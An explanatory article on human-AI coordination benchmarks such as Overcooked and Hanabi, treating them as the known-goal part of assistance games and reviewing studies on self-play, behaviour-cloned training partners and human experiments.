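# Human-AI coordination benchmarks as a subproblem of assistance games

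## What part of helping a person do Overcooked and Hanabi test?

Human-AI coordination benchmarks are cooperative games that researchers use to measure how well an AI agent works with a partner it has never met. The two dominant ones are Overcooked, a simplified version of a video game in which cooks share a kitchen, and Hanabi, a card game in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. In both games, the players share one score and know from the start how scoring works.

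Someone who wants help in the kitchen has a dish in mind, and the helper often has to work out which. An *assistance game* models this situation mathematically as a two-player game in which a human and an AI share a reward that only the human knows at the start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its original name. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from what they do. The AI in an assistance game has to find out the goal and also fit its actions to the way this particular person pursues it. Overcooked and Hanabi test only the second of these tasks.

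### The assistance game

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the game by these parts:

- a set of states S, where a state describes everything about the shared situation except the goal;
- two sets of actions, Aᴴ for the human and Aᴿ for the assistant (R for "robot");
- a set Θ of possible *reward parameters*, one of which, θ, is the actual goal;
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which gives both players the same number of points for what they do in a state, given the goal;
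- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later points count for less.

Each game starts with a state and a θ drawn from a distribution p(s₁, θ). Only the human sees θ, but the assistant knows which goals are more likely than others. At each step, each player chooses an action, both receive the same reward, and the state changes with probabilities that depend on both actions.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A very simple one for Overcooked would be "if a soup is ready and your hands are empty, fetch a dish; otherwise fetch an onion". The human's policy, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), depends on the state and the goal. The assistant's policy, πᴿ(aᴿ | h), has no θ in it. In its place stands h, the history of states and actions so far, because the human's past behaviour is the assistant's evidence about what she wants. A pair of policies earns the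 joint expected return

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],

the average total of discounted rewards over everything chance might do, including the draw of θ. Hold the human's policy fixed, and the assistant policy that makes J as large as possible is the *best response* to it. The same idea extends to a mixture of partners, in which case the best response earns the most on average over the mixture. The best response to an Overcooked partner who only ever fills the top pot is to deliver soups from the top pot.

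*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) uses an example called ChefWorld, in which a person and a robot cook from spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach; salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. Only the robot can purée or toast. The state is the condition of the three ingredients, θ is the recipe the person has in mind, and the pair earns a reward only for cooking that recipe. Suppose she wants soup, but the robot initially expects salad, and she waits on her second turn. If the robot assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe, it learns too little from this and the meal fails. If it instead assumes she chooses her actions partly to inform it, it can reason that she would have added the spinach by now if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup.

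With four possible recipes and a slightly error-prone simulated cook, pairs that reasoned in this second way made the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the cook ignored what the robot could infer and the robot interpreted her actions literally. The simulated cook in the better pair behaved just as the robot's model predicted, so the 97% figure measures how well a pair does once it has mutual understanding. It doesn't show how a pair would reach that understanding.

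Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the same point with a numerical example. A person makes two office supplies by hand, then a robot makes many more. Her preference θ runs from 0 (only staples matter) to 1 (only paperclips matter), and a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and every value was equally likely beforehand. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips, and the robot concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52, or about 48. If she makes one of each instead, she loses a little value on her own two items, but the robot can respond with 50 of each, for a total of 51. This works only if the robot interprets one of each as a sign that she values both nearly equally.

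That proviso is a coordination problem within the goal-inference problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of policies can be found by solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of a single agent that acts without seeing the full state, with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. But this pair is the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, which the paper distinguishes from solving the game. When several pairs are equally good, each player may choose a policy from a different pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left that case to future work in a footnote. Fisac and colleagues illustrate it with a person who wants a blue or a red object and can press a blue or a red button. Pressing the blue button for the red object is as good a code as the obvious one, as long as both sides expect it.

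### What remains when everyone knows the goal

If θ is fixed at one value and announced to both players, the reward becomes R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the human's policy becomes πᴴ(aᴴ | s), and the assistant has no goal left to infer. The result is a *common-payoff game*, in which all players receive the same reward. It is also a *known-goal game*, because every player knows the reward function. The quantity to maximise is still J(πᴴ, πᴿ), and the only part of it the assistant doesn't know is πᴴ, which describes what the person will do.

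If the assistant also knew the person's policy, πᴴ, it could treat the person's choices as a predictable part of the environment, like the cooking time of a soup, and learn its best response by trial and error. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the Overcooked benchmark, trained an agent this way, using a program that imitates human players in place of the person. But the assistant doesn't know a real person's policy, and a wrong guess loses points even when both players want exactly the same thing.

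The same paper gives an example of such a wrong guess. A person stands next to the dish dispenser with a finished soup nearby, while the AI faces a pot that still needs an onion. Given the kitchen's layout, the ideal plan is for the person to turn round and add the onion while the AI fetches a dish and delivers the soup. But anyone watching would guess that the person is about to pick up a dish. An AI that expects her to play ideally goes to its own dish dispenser, so both of them fetch dishes and nobody adds the onion, even though both understand the goal.

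So the assistant still has to infer how its partner works from the partner's behaviour, but no longer has to infer what the partner wants. Without a hidden θ, the person has no reason to slow down and teach the goal, as the cook in ChefWorld did by waiting, and the assistant can never be confidently wrong about what counts as success.

### The argument for studying the pieces separately

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the Overcooked study, argued for this split in 2019 when discussing what the work might mean for AI alignment. He thought the assistance game was a good general picture but extremely hard to solve. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn reward, works poorly when it has to learn a person's preferences and learn to coordinate with them at the same time. Attempts to scale up a whole assistance game therefore end up with environments that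 involve little strategy. Shah concluded that it was better to make progress on the parts.

Preference learning already had most of the attention. Shah observed that when people spoke of progress on this agenda, they usually meant work that simplified the problem to a single agent learning a reward from human demonstrations or from human comparisons between outcomes. But a helper that knows exactly what you want can still get in your way, for example by blocking your path to the stove. Overcooked lets researchers study coordination, the neglected part, on its own by assuming that the agent knows the true reward. Shah expected that any approach to alignment built on assistance games would need such work sooner or later. He was less sure that assistance games were the right approach, and he noted that they might not solve inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the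 objective its designers trained it for.

He offered two further reasons. The first was a broad intuition, for which he had no concrete story, that an AI system will need to coordinate with agents unlike itself. The second was his best guess at how the research would matter most, which was by giving researchers who build useful systems a convenient testbed that reveals problems early, so that they can fix them. He and (mostly) Micah Carroll had spent time tidying the code for that purpose. He also asked readers to treat all these reasons as rationalisations after the fact.

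In their paper, Carroll and colleagues argue from the difference between competition and collaboration. They did not arrive at Overcooked by taking an assistance game and removing preference learning. Nothing in the benchmark's design guarantees that a solution to it will work as part of a solution to the full assistance game.

On the other hand, Shah's premise about tractability has fared reasonably well. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm easily builds houses in a Minecraft-like world when it knows the plan, but struggles to help when only the human knows it. Their own algorithm is much better at helping, however.

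*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game. In each round, the human sees a goal and takes one action, and the assistant sees only that action and responds with one of its own. A joint policy specifies a human action for every goal and an assistant response to every human action. With ten goals and ten actions for each player, there are 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁰ joint policies. The paper gives efficient algorithms whose reward approaches a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best joint policy's reward. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which few computer scientists believe.

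This limit comes from having to serve many goals with a limited set of actions. It applies even if one central planner chooses both policies, so it isn't caused by the players misunderstanding each other. With a single known goal, the limit disappears, because the planner only has to find the largest entry in a ten-by-ten table of action pairs.

The need to coordinate has a separate effect in the analysis, which is to slow learning. If the human and the assistant start with a shared code that maps sequences of human actions to assistant policies, their total shortfall after T rounds (measured against that 63%) grows roughly as T^(1/2). Without a shared code, the best bound in the paper is roughly T^(3/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, an average shortfall of one percent takes ten thousand rounds with the code and a hundred million without it. Shah argued from the practical limits of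 deep reinforcement learning, but in this model at least, his two subproblems are distinct sources of difficulty.

### Overcooked, where both players see everything

The benchmark version of Overcooked puts two cooks on a small grid with pots, counters, a serving area and dispensers with unlimited onions and dishes. At each timestep a cook moves up, down, left or right, does nothing, or interacts with the tile in front. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot and leave them for 20 timesteps. A cook then has to put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving area, which earns both cooks 20 points. Carroll and colleagues scored their agents over games of 400 timesteps.

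The only dish in Overcooked is onion soup, so any difficulty comes from the kitchen layout. The original study used five layouts.

| Layout | What makes it hard |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share one tight space and collide very easily. |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for some of the work, so the pair does well only if both choose the tasks that suit their side. |
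| Coordination Ring | The cooks travel between opposite corners of a ring and get in each other's way unless their routes fit together. |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone. Collisions are no longer a problem, but the pair needs a joint plan. |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across the counter beats carrying them around it, and this is not obvious. |

Both cooks see the entire kitchen. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, spell out what follows from this. Each player can compute all the optimal joint policies from the current state, without remembering or interpreting anything the partner did earlier, and can then carry out its share of one of them. Two such players fail only if they choose joint policies that clash at once. Chance plays no part in the original kitchen either, so a pair that had met beforehand could in principle memorise 400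 moves each and never look up. All the uncertainty is about the partner, and a human partner adds plenty of it, because people do not compute optimal joint policies. (Gessler and colleagues' successor benchmark narrows each cook's view and hides some information, such as the current recipe.)

### Hanabi, where each player sees what the other cannot

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) proposed Hanabi as a test for AI because the game is built around hidden information. Two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5, so if a player discards a 5, the team can no longer score that stack's last point. Players hold five cards each in games of two or three and four each in larger games, with the cards facing outward so that only the other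 players can see them.

On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player names a colour or rank and points out every card of that kind in one other player's hand. This uses one of the group's eight information tokens, and discarding a card returns one. A player can play a card without knowing what it is. If it is the next card in its colour's stack, it stays there. Otherwise, the group loses the card and one of its three lives. Completing a stack also returns a token.

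The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the group loses its third life, or one round after somebody draws the last card. The group scores a point for each card in the stacks, up to 25, but the published rules give zero to a group that runs out of lives. Researchers do not all follow that rule, which makes averages from different papers hard to compare. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), for instance, let players in its human tests keep the points they had when the lives ran out.

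Players have too few hints to tell each other everything about their cards. Bard and colleagues count at most 29 in a game, fewer with more players, while each of the 25 cards that the group wants to play has both a colour and a rank. Good players therefore also infer information from one another's choices. One example is a move that experienced players call the *finesse*. Suppose the red stack is empty, and Ann tells Cy that he holds a 2. It is the red 2, which nobody can play yet, but Cy will assume that Ann pointed it out because it is playable. Bob, who plays before Cy and can see Cy's card, foresees this mistake and wonders why Ann would invite it. The sensible explanation is that Bob himself holds the red 1, probably as his newest card. He plays that card without seeing it, and Cy can then play the red 2, so the group plays two cards from one hint.

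This is closer to ChefWorld than anything in Overcooked. Ann knows something her partners don't, she can convey it only through moves that also affect the score, and they have to work out why she chose this one. But what she knows is about the cards, and every player already knows that the group wants to complete the stacks. Unlike in an assistance game, every player also has private knowledge, which makes planning harder in general. Cooperative games in which players see different things are called decentralised POMDPs, and finding the best joint policy for them is NEXP-complete, which in practice means running times that grow doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that assistance games avoid this difficulty because θ is the only private information and only one player has it. They reduce to single-agent POMDPs, which are only PSPACE-complete. Announcing the goal therefore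 simplifies a game like Overcooked much more than a game like Hanabi.

### Conventions and strangers

A *convention* is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if both partners follow it. In Coordination Ring, for example, both players can go clockwise or both can go counterclockwise. Conventions in Hanabi can be far stranger. Hu and colleagues found a trained agent that used a hint about one colour to mean "discard your first card", while the agent they paired it with took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Each agent was correct under the convention it had learned.

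Hand-written programs can score almost perfectly at Hanabi when all the players share a private code. HatBot, one of several that Bard and colleagues examined, works out a recommended move for each teammate, adds up the numbers assigned to those moves, and gives the hint that stands for the sum. Each teammate can see the other hands, so it can work out what HatBot recommended to everyone else and subtract those numbers to find its own move. A program with a similar encoding averaged 24.89 points out of 25 in five-player games with copies of itself. The decoding would fail if the team included even one player who didn't know the code. SmartBot, which tracks what the other players publicly know, also assumes that they all use its own rules. When they don't, it can rule out every possible value for one of its cards.

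*Self-play* means training an agent with copies of itself. An agent's *self-play score* is what it earns with its own copy or training partner, and its *cross-play score* is what it earns with an agent from a separate training run. If one run produces the pair of policies (π₁, π₂) and another produces (π₁′, π₂′), then J(π₁, π₂) is a self-play score and J(π₁, π₂′) is a cross-play score. Cross-play is *between seeds* when the runs use the same algorithm and differ only in the seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices. Ten agents that Gessler and colleagues trained on Counter Circuit averaged 163 points a game (about eight soups) in self-play and 59 points (about three soups) in cross-play.

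*Zero-shot coordination* means coordinating with a partner never met in training, as when an agent joins a stranger in Coordination Ring and has to avoid collisions from the first lap. In the strict sense, which goes back to Hu and colleagues, the stranger trained independently by the same method. Hu and colleagues imagine several AI designers who cannot coordinate on what their agents learn, and ask which learning rule all of them should adopt. For the ring, a good rule would have to produce agents that circle in the same direction in every run, or agents whose behaviour works in either direction. Self-play does neither in an example that Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) give in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Robots trained by self-play learn to swerve left in some runs and right in others, at random, so they crash into robots from other runs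 half the time.

*Ad hoc teamwork* is cooperation with unfamiliar teammates, whoever built them and however they were trained. The agent cannot arrange anything with them beforehand or change how they play. Bard and colleagues suggest a version for Hanabi in which the agent watches its future teammates play ten games together, then joins them for one. These teammates might follow human-style conventions or HatBot's arithmetic, and the agent has to cope with either.

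Researchers disagree about how zero-shot coordination relates to ad hoc teamwork. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players have identical rewards. They define ad hoc teamwork to also allow private aims that don't conflict with the common task. Treutlein and colleagues instead say that an ad hoc agent learns a best response to some distribution of teammates, however badly those teammates coordinate, whereas zero-shot coordination assumes that everyone is trying to be easy to coordinate with. On this view, if most of the likely teammates run clockwise, the ad hoc agent should too, whether or not an independent copy of itself would do the same.

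A person fits neither definition neatly. She wasn't trained by the same algorithm as the AI, so high cross-play between seeds doesn't show that an agent will cooperate well with her. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) call high cross-play necessary but not sufficient. They argue that an algorithm whose own runs cannot cooperate with each other is unlikely to produce agents that cooperate with anyone else. They add that people who have never practised together often agree on a published set of Hanabi conventions before they play, which the strict definition overlooks.

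The person is not an arbitrary stranger either. Shah illustrated this with a game in which two players win by saying the same word, "heads" or "tails". An AI could probably win with a human, because people's habits are known, but it would have no hope with a partner drawn from all possible agents. He thought that, in general, the more kinds of partner an agent must be ready for, the less well it can coordinate with any of them.

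## Why does self-play fail with people, and does training against a human model help?

Self-play prepares an agent for one kind of partner, a copy of itself. Programs trained against other AI players, often their own past versions, have had impressive results against human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft, even though people play differently and put the programs in situations unlike those they practised. Carroll and colleagues attributed this success to the games being competitive, and predicted that the same kind of training would go wrong in a cooperative game.

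### When the other player makes a mistake

Two tiny games illustrate the prediction. In each, the AI goes left or right, then the human goes left or right, and the game ends.

The first game is zero-sum, so whatever the AI wins, the human loses. If the AI goes right, the human can hold it to 3 points by going left or give it 7 by going right. If the AI goes left, the human can hold it to fewer than 3. The AI assumes the human makes no mistakes, so it goes right and expects 3. The human then goes right by mistake, and the AI gets 7, which is 4 more than it expected.

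The second is a common-payoff game. If the AI goes left, the human can earn both players 8 points by going right or 1 by going left. The AI again plans for a human who makes no mistakes, so it goes left and expects 8. The human goes left by mistake, and both get 1, which is the worst outcome in the game and 7 points less than the AI expected.

The zero-sum case is an instance of a general result. Write u(π, σ) for the AI's payoff when it follows policy π and the other player follows σ. A pair (π\*, σ\*) is an *equilibrium* if neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent wants u to be small, so σ\* must already make u(π\*, σ) as small as possible. Therefore

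u(π\*, σ) ≥ u(π\*, σ\*) for every σ.

If self-play reaches an equilibrium, the agent has a *minimax* guarantee that it will get at least the equilibrium payoff against any new opponent, however strange.

In a common-payoff game, the partner wants the shared return J to be large, so σ\* must already make J(π\*, σ) as large as possible. The inequality turns round:

J(π\*, σ) ≤ J(π\*, σ\*) for every σ.

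When self-play reaches an equilibrium, no new partner can improve on the self-play score, but the definition of an equilibrium doesn't limit how far a new partner can lower it.

MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, measure this risk as *vulnerability*, the payoff a player expects from its training partners minus the worst payoff it could get with new ones. For an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, vulnerability is at most zero. They contrast this with a game in which two players each choose a or b and get 1 point apiece if they match and nothing otherwise. An agent that learned to choose a has a vulnerability of 1, its entire payoff, because an equally competent new partner may have learned to choose b.

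Planning for the worst possible partner does not help an agent choose a policy in Overcooked. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* that a hostile partner can block every delivery by standing in front of the serving area. In layouts where this is possible, every policy scores zero in the worst case, so worst-case scores cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones.

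Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play doesn't guarantee good cooperation with people, even with infinite computing power and memory, because people use only a few of the many conventions that would work. For example, agents that invented a language through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

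In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory and also support each other's moves. DORA, an earlier self-play program, reached superhuman strength in a two-player zero-sum version. In the full game, it played well with copies of itself but poorly with other agents.

Even in zero-sum games, the guarantee holds only for equilibrium policies, which self-play doesn't always produce. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that a single network playing itself can circle an equilibrium without converging to it. In that case, the average of its policies over training converges, but the final policy doesn't.

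### A clone for training and a proxy for testing

If self-play fails because it prepares an agent for the wrong partner, training with a more human-like partner should help. Carroll and colleagues tested this in Overcooked. They recorded pairs of people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, playing each layout for about 1,200 timesteps. They discarded recordings that stopped early or scored below roughly what one person could earn alone (220 points in Cramped Room). That left only 12 recordings for Forced Coordination and 15 to 17 for each of the other layouts.

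They divided each layout's recordings at random into two groups and trained a separate imitation program on each. The method was *behaviour cloning*, the supervised learning of a policy that predicts recorded human actions. The program receives a description of the kitchen and outputs a probability for each of the six possible actions. Training adjusts its policy π̂ᴴ to make

−Σ log π̂ᴴ(aᴴ | s)

as small as possible, where the sum runs over the recorded moments and aᴴ is what the person did in state s. The program is penalised heavily when it gives a low probability to something the person really did.

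A neural network can learn little from so few recordings. To help the programs generalise, the researchers described each state with 64 hand-picked features, such as the relative positions of the nearest onion and the other player. Some programs still got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them act at random after three timesteps in one place.

The researchers used one of the two programs, the *clone*, as a training partner and the other, the *human proxy*, in place of a person during evaluation. If they had used the same program for both, an agent could have scored well just by learning that program's quirks. They trained five versions of each program and hand-picked a proxy that played slightly better than the clone, because an imitation usually plays worse than the person it imitates.

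The next step was to place the clone inside the environment. Suppose T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability that the kitchen moves from state s to state s′ after the two cooks act. With the clone as the other cook, the agent faces

T̂(s′ | s, aᴿ) = Σ π̂ᴴ(aᴴ | s) T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ),

where the sum runs over the clone's possible actions. The agent can treat this as an ordinary single-player game in which some of the scenery happens to carry onions. The researchers trained it with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update.

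On most layouts, an agent trained with the clone from the start never learned to cook properly and left the clone to earn the points. The researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone. In Cramped Room, the agent practised only with itself for the first 500,000 timesteps and only with the clone after 3 million. Forced Coordination needed no self-play phase, because neither cook can earn points there alone.

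### How the agents did with the proxy

The researchers compared this clone-trained agent with several others, which differ in the partner they prepare for.

| Agent | Partner it prepares for |
|---|---|
| Self-play | A copy of itself, using PPO |
| Population-based training | The members of a group of three agents that learn together |
| Imitation | None, because the clone itself plays |
| Clone-trained | The clone, using PPO after a start in self-play |
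| Gold standard | The proxy itself, also using PPO |
| Joint planner | An ideal cook who follows the best joint plan |
| Model-based planner | The clone or the proxy, whose next action it looks up |

*Population-based training* is meant to make an agent less dependent on one partner. The three agents practise in all pairings, and then a copy of the best performer replaces the worst. The copy has slightly different learning settings, such as how fast it learns.

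The self-play and population-based agents scored very well with their own training partners. When paired with the proxy, they struggled to match even the imitation agent, which had been trained to predict human moves, not to score points. The clone-trained agent outscored the self-play and population-based agents, with the imitation agent usually in between.

The gold-standard agent trained with the same proxy it was tested with, but together they scored less than two self-play agents because the proxy plays imperfectly. With the proxy as partner, the self-play agent scored less than the gold standard because it had trained for the wrong partner. Training with the clone closes part of this gap, and Carroll and colleagues attribute the rest to differences between the clone and the proxy.

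However, in one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, an agent paired with the proxy outscored two agents playing together. This could not happen if the two agents had reached a true equilibrium. The researchers took this as a sign that deep reinforcement learning had trouble learning the proxy's role.

This was an easy test of the clone. The clone and the proxy were built with the same algorithm and features, using recordings from the same pool of people, so the clone probably resembles the proxy more than it resembles a real person, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge.

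### The planner that went round in circles

A planner computes its moves by searching ahead, so it has no training partners to adapt to. The joint planner finds an efficient way for two cooks to make the next three deliveries, takes the first step of its own part, observes what its partner did and plans again. The search was computationally feasible on only two layouts. On those layouts, two copies of the planner outscored two self-play agents, but with the proxy the planner scored far below what it could have with an accurate model of the proxy. Much of the loss seemed to come from the planner's assumption that its partner would move with perfect efficiency, when the proxy moved much more slowly.

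The model-based planner looks up what its partner will do and plans around that. It did well when it had the proxy's exact policy, but it often earned little or no reward when it planned with the clone's policy and then played with the proxy, even though the clone had been a useful training partner for the PPO agent.

The difference arises because the researchers made both imitation programs deterministic to keep the search manageable. Each program always took its most probable action, and the kitchen has no chance events. If the planner and the proxy ever return to an earlier state, they therefore repeat the same sequence of actions until the game ends.

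Suppose the two cooks meet in a narrow passage. The clone's most probable action is to step aside, and the proxy's is to stand still. The planner walks forward, bumps into the proxy and ends up in the same state as before. It plans again with the same model, so it makes the same wrong prediction. This can happen even if the clone's probability of stepping aside is 51% and the proxy's is 49%, because each program always takes its most probable action. In the PPO experiments, the players chose their actions with some randomness, which eventually gets a pair out of such a loop.

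### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people and paired each with one type of agent: self-play, population-based or clone-trained. Everyone played all five layouts in the same order. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both others in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two.

The agent types differed significantly in an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between types with the scatter within each type (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). If the type of agent made no difference, differences this large would arise less than 1% of the time. In pairwise comparisons, the clone-trained agent did better than the agents trained by self-play (p = .01) and by population-based training (p < .01).

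The result is less secure than those figures suggest, because the researchers removed 41 games before the analysis. In many of these, people had mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would break it. The removals fell almost evenly across the three agents, so they don't obviously favour one of them, but real users also experiment with new machines. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06), while the advantage over population-based training remained. The paper again reports p < .01 for the overall test with these games included, but the result it gives, F(2,250) = 4.10, corresponds to a p of about .02.

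The figure of 224 also shows that the test counted games rather than people. Five games by one person are not independent, and treating them as if they were tends to make a difference between groups look more certain than it is.

A larger study supports the main finding, though. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, rebuilt the experiment with their own software, recordings and clones. They had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, with every type of agent, and their analysis allowed for differences between people. Teams with a clone-trained agent again delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play agent (p < .001). (The new method that the study introduced, fictitious co-play, uses no human data and beat both.)

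In some of the 2019 layouts, a person paired with the clone-trained agent outscored two people playing together. Carroll and colleagues did not test the clone with people, but an imitation rarely outperforms the players it imitates, so they inferred that the clone-trained agent would have scored higher with a person than the clone would have in those layouts.

They traced the uneven gains to differences in how well the clone modelled people and how well the reinforcement learning worked. Both went well in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two positions in Asymmetric Advantages. In the other position, the learning went badly, and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a very poor model, so the agent had still trained with a partner unlike real people. Pairs of clones also scored well below the average human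 pair in those two layouts. Strouse and colleagues found their own clones weaker in the same two layouts, so the cause is unlikely to be one bad batch of recordings.

### Why population-based training did no better

In the 2019 study, population-based training did not produce the more flexible partner it was supposed to. One reason is that any agents that learn together in a common-payoff game score higher when their habits match, so training pushes them towards the same habits. If they all settle on one route round the kitchen, the group is hardly more varied than a single self-play agent.

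The group also had only three agents. Once a copy of the best agent replaces the worst, two of the three are nearly identical. Strouse and colleagues suggest that this may have eliminated what little variety there was, and they cite an earlier finding that population-based training gives poorer results with ten or fewer agents. They trained 32 agents together, without replacing any, and this group did significantly better with people than self-play did. It delivered about as many soups as their clone-trained agent, but people preferred the clone-trained agent as a partner (p = .003).

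The two studies also used different learning algorithms and gave the agents different views of the kitchen, so population size may not explain the whole difference in results. The 2019 result is therefore good evidence against training with a population of three, but weak evidence against training with populations in general.

### What went wrong in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues watched the games to find out what the scores were measuring, and they presented their explanations as speculation.

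In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. An agent would wait for the person to serve a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. The clone-trained agent learned to use either pot, depending on the situation. This improvement did not fully carry over to the later study by Strouse and colleagues, which measured pot use on a scale from 0 (equal use) to 1 (use of only one pot). People scored 0.14, but the self-play and clone-trained agents both strongly preferred a single pot.

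In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-based agents usually acted as if traffic would move in only one direction for each part of the job. People had no fixed preference, so they ran into the agents, and the collisions continued until the people gave way. The clone-trained agent tended to adapt to the person's choice of route when carrying onions, but when carrying a dish to collect a soup, it took the shorter route even if a person was in the way.

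People could work around a third failure. In Cramped Room, self-play agents carrying a soup always took the same path to the serving area, even when a person in the top right corner was blocking it and another path was open. People noticed this and learned to stay out of that corner.

The proxy cannot learn to work around its partner as people do. Carroll and colleagues guess that this is why the clone-trained agent's advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy, since the most rigid agents gain the most from a partner who works around them. If so, a simulated test exaggerates the difference between agents, and a small difference in a human study may hide how much harder people worked with some agents than with others, since a person who spends the game dodging her partner can still score respectably.

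Other recordings also show people changing as they play. In the Overcooked studies in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), human pairs' scores rose from one game to the next as they worked out a shared strategy. People paired with an AI tended to deliver the soups and left more of the onions to their partner, with no visible effect on the score.

An agent trained with a fixed clone does not learn to expect its partner to adapt. The clone's policy is set before the agent's training begins, so the clone responds to the hundredth collision exactly as it did to the first. The agent therefore has no reason to establish a routine that a person could pick up, or to accept a slightly lower reward now to help them learn something useful. Carroll and colleagues proposed clones with a memory, or an explicit model of how people learn. Later work, such as *NestRL* (2026), trains agents specifically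 for mutual adaptation.

### How good does the human model have to be?

Researchers still use the clone and the five kitchens, so the faults in the clones affect much more than the original study. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) uses a clone-trained agent as its baseline for learning from human data, and *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) evaluates agents with a cloned partner in the same five layouts.

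Knott and colleagues identify two weaknesses in training an agent with a behaviour-cloned model of a person. First, the clone acts like a person only in situations that resemble the recordings. A small error puts it in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where it makes a larger one, and the errors compound. An agent trained with the clone by reinforcement learning can then adapt to behaviour that no person would show. Second, people differ, and training with one clone doesn't reward the agent for learning to work with anyone else.

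*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found such a lack of variety by comparing clones with the original recordings in three layouts. For each game, it calculated the share of onions and the share of deliveries that one player handled. People divided the work in ways that the clones never did.

The recordings of human play may be unusual. According to *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024), 58% of the actions in the human data are "do nothing", perhaps because the game ran too fast for people to respond. In the 2019 games between people and agents, 400 timesteps took a minute, which leaves 0.15 seconds for each move. A clone of such players spends much of its time standing still, so training with it may teach an agent to be patient more than it teaches anything specific about human strategy. Patience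 is still useful, because Strouse and colleagues also observed that people rarely move, and an agent trained only with fast, expert copies of itself will hardly ever have seen a partner stand still.

One way to improve a clone is to combine it with planning. Bakhtin and colleagues model a player i in Diplomacy as someone who maximises

uᵢ(π) − λ · D(πᵢ, τᵢ),

where uᵢ(π) is the player's expected payoff, τᵢ is a cloned human policy and D measures how far the player's own policy πᵢ departs from it. (D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) A large λ describes someone who sticks closely to human habits, and a small λ describes someone who mostly pursues reward. Their agent, Diplodocus, models the other players with a range of values but plays with a small λ itself, so it responds to human-like play without copying its mistakes.

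In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among players with more than two games. Starting self-play from a cloned policy had not been enough, because further training led the agent away from conventions that people could work with. But Diplomacy rewards individual skill as well as cooperation, so we can't tell from the tournament how much of their success came from better coordination.

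### Human habits or just more variety?

The clone's resemblance to people may have had little to do with the 2019 result. A clone also acts more randomly than a self-play agent. It wanders, pauses and leaves things in odd places, so an agent that trains with it sees many more states of the kitchen. Perhaps the agent just learned to cope with unfamiliar situations, and would have learned this from any sufficiently erratic partner.

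Carroll and colleagues raised this possibility but thought it unlikely, for two reasons. Population-based training should also make an agent more robust, yet it failed in much the same way as self-play. The joint planner also did badly with the proxy, even though a planner can handle any state by replanning from there.

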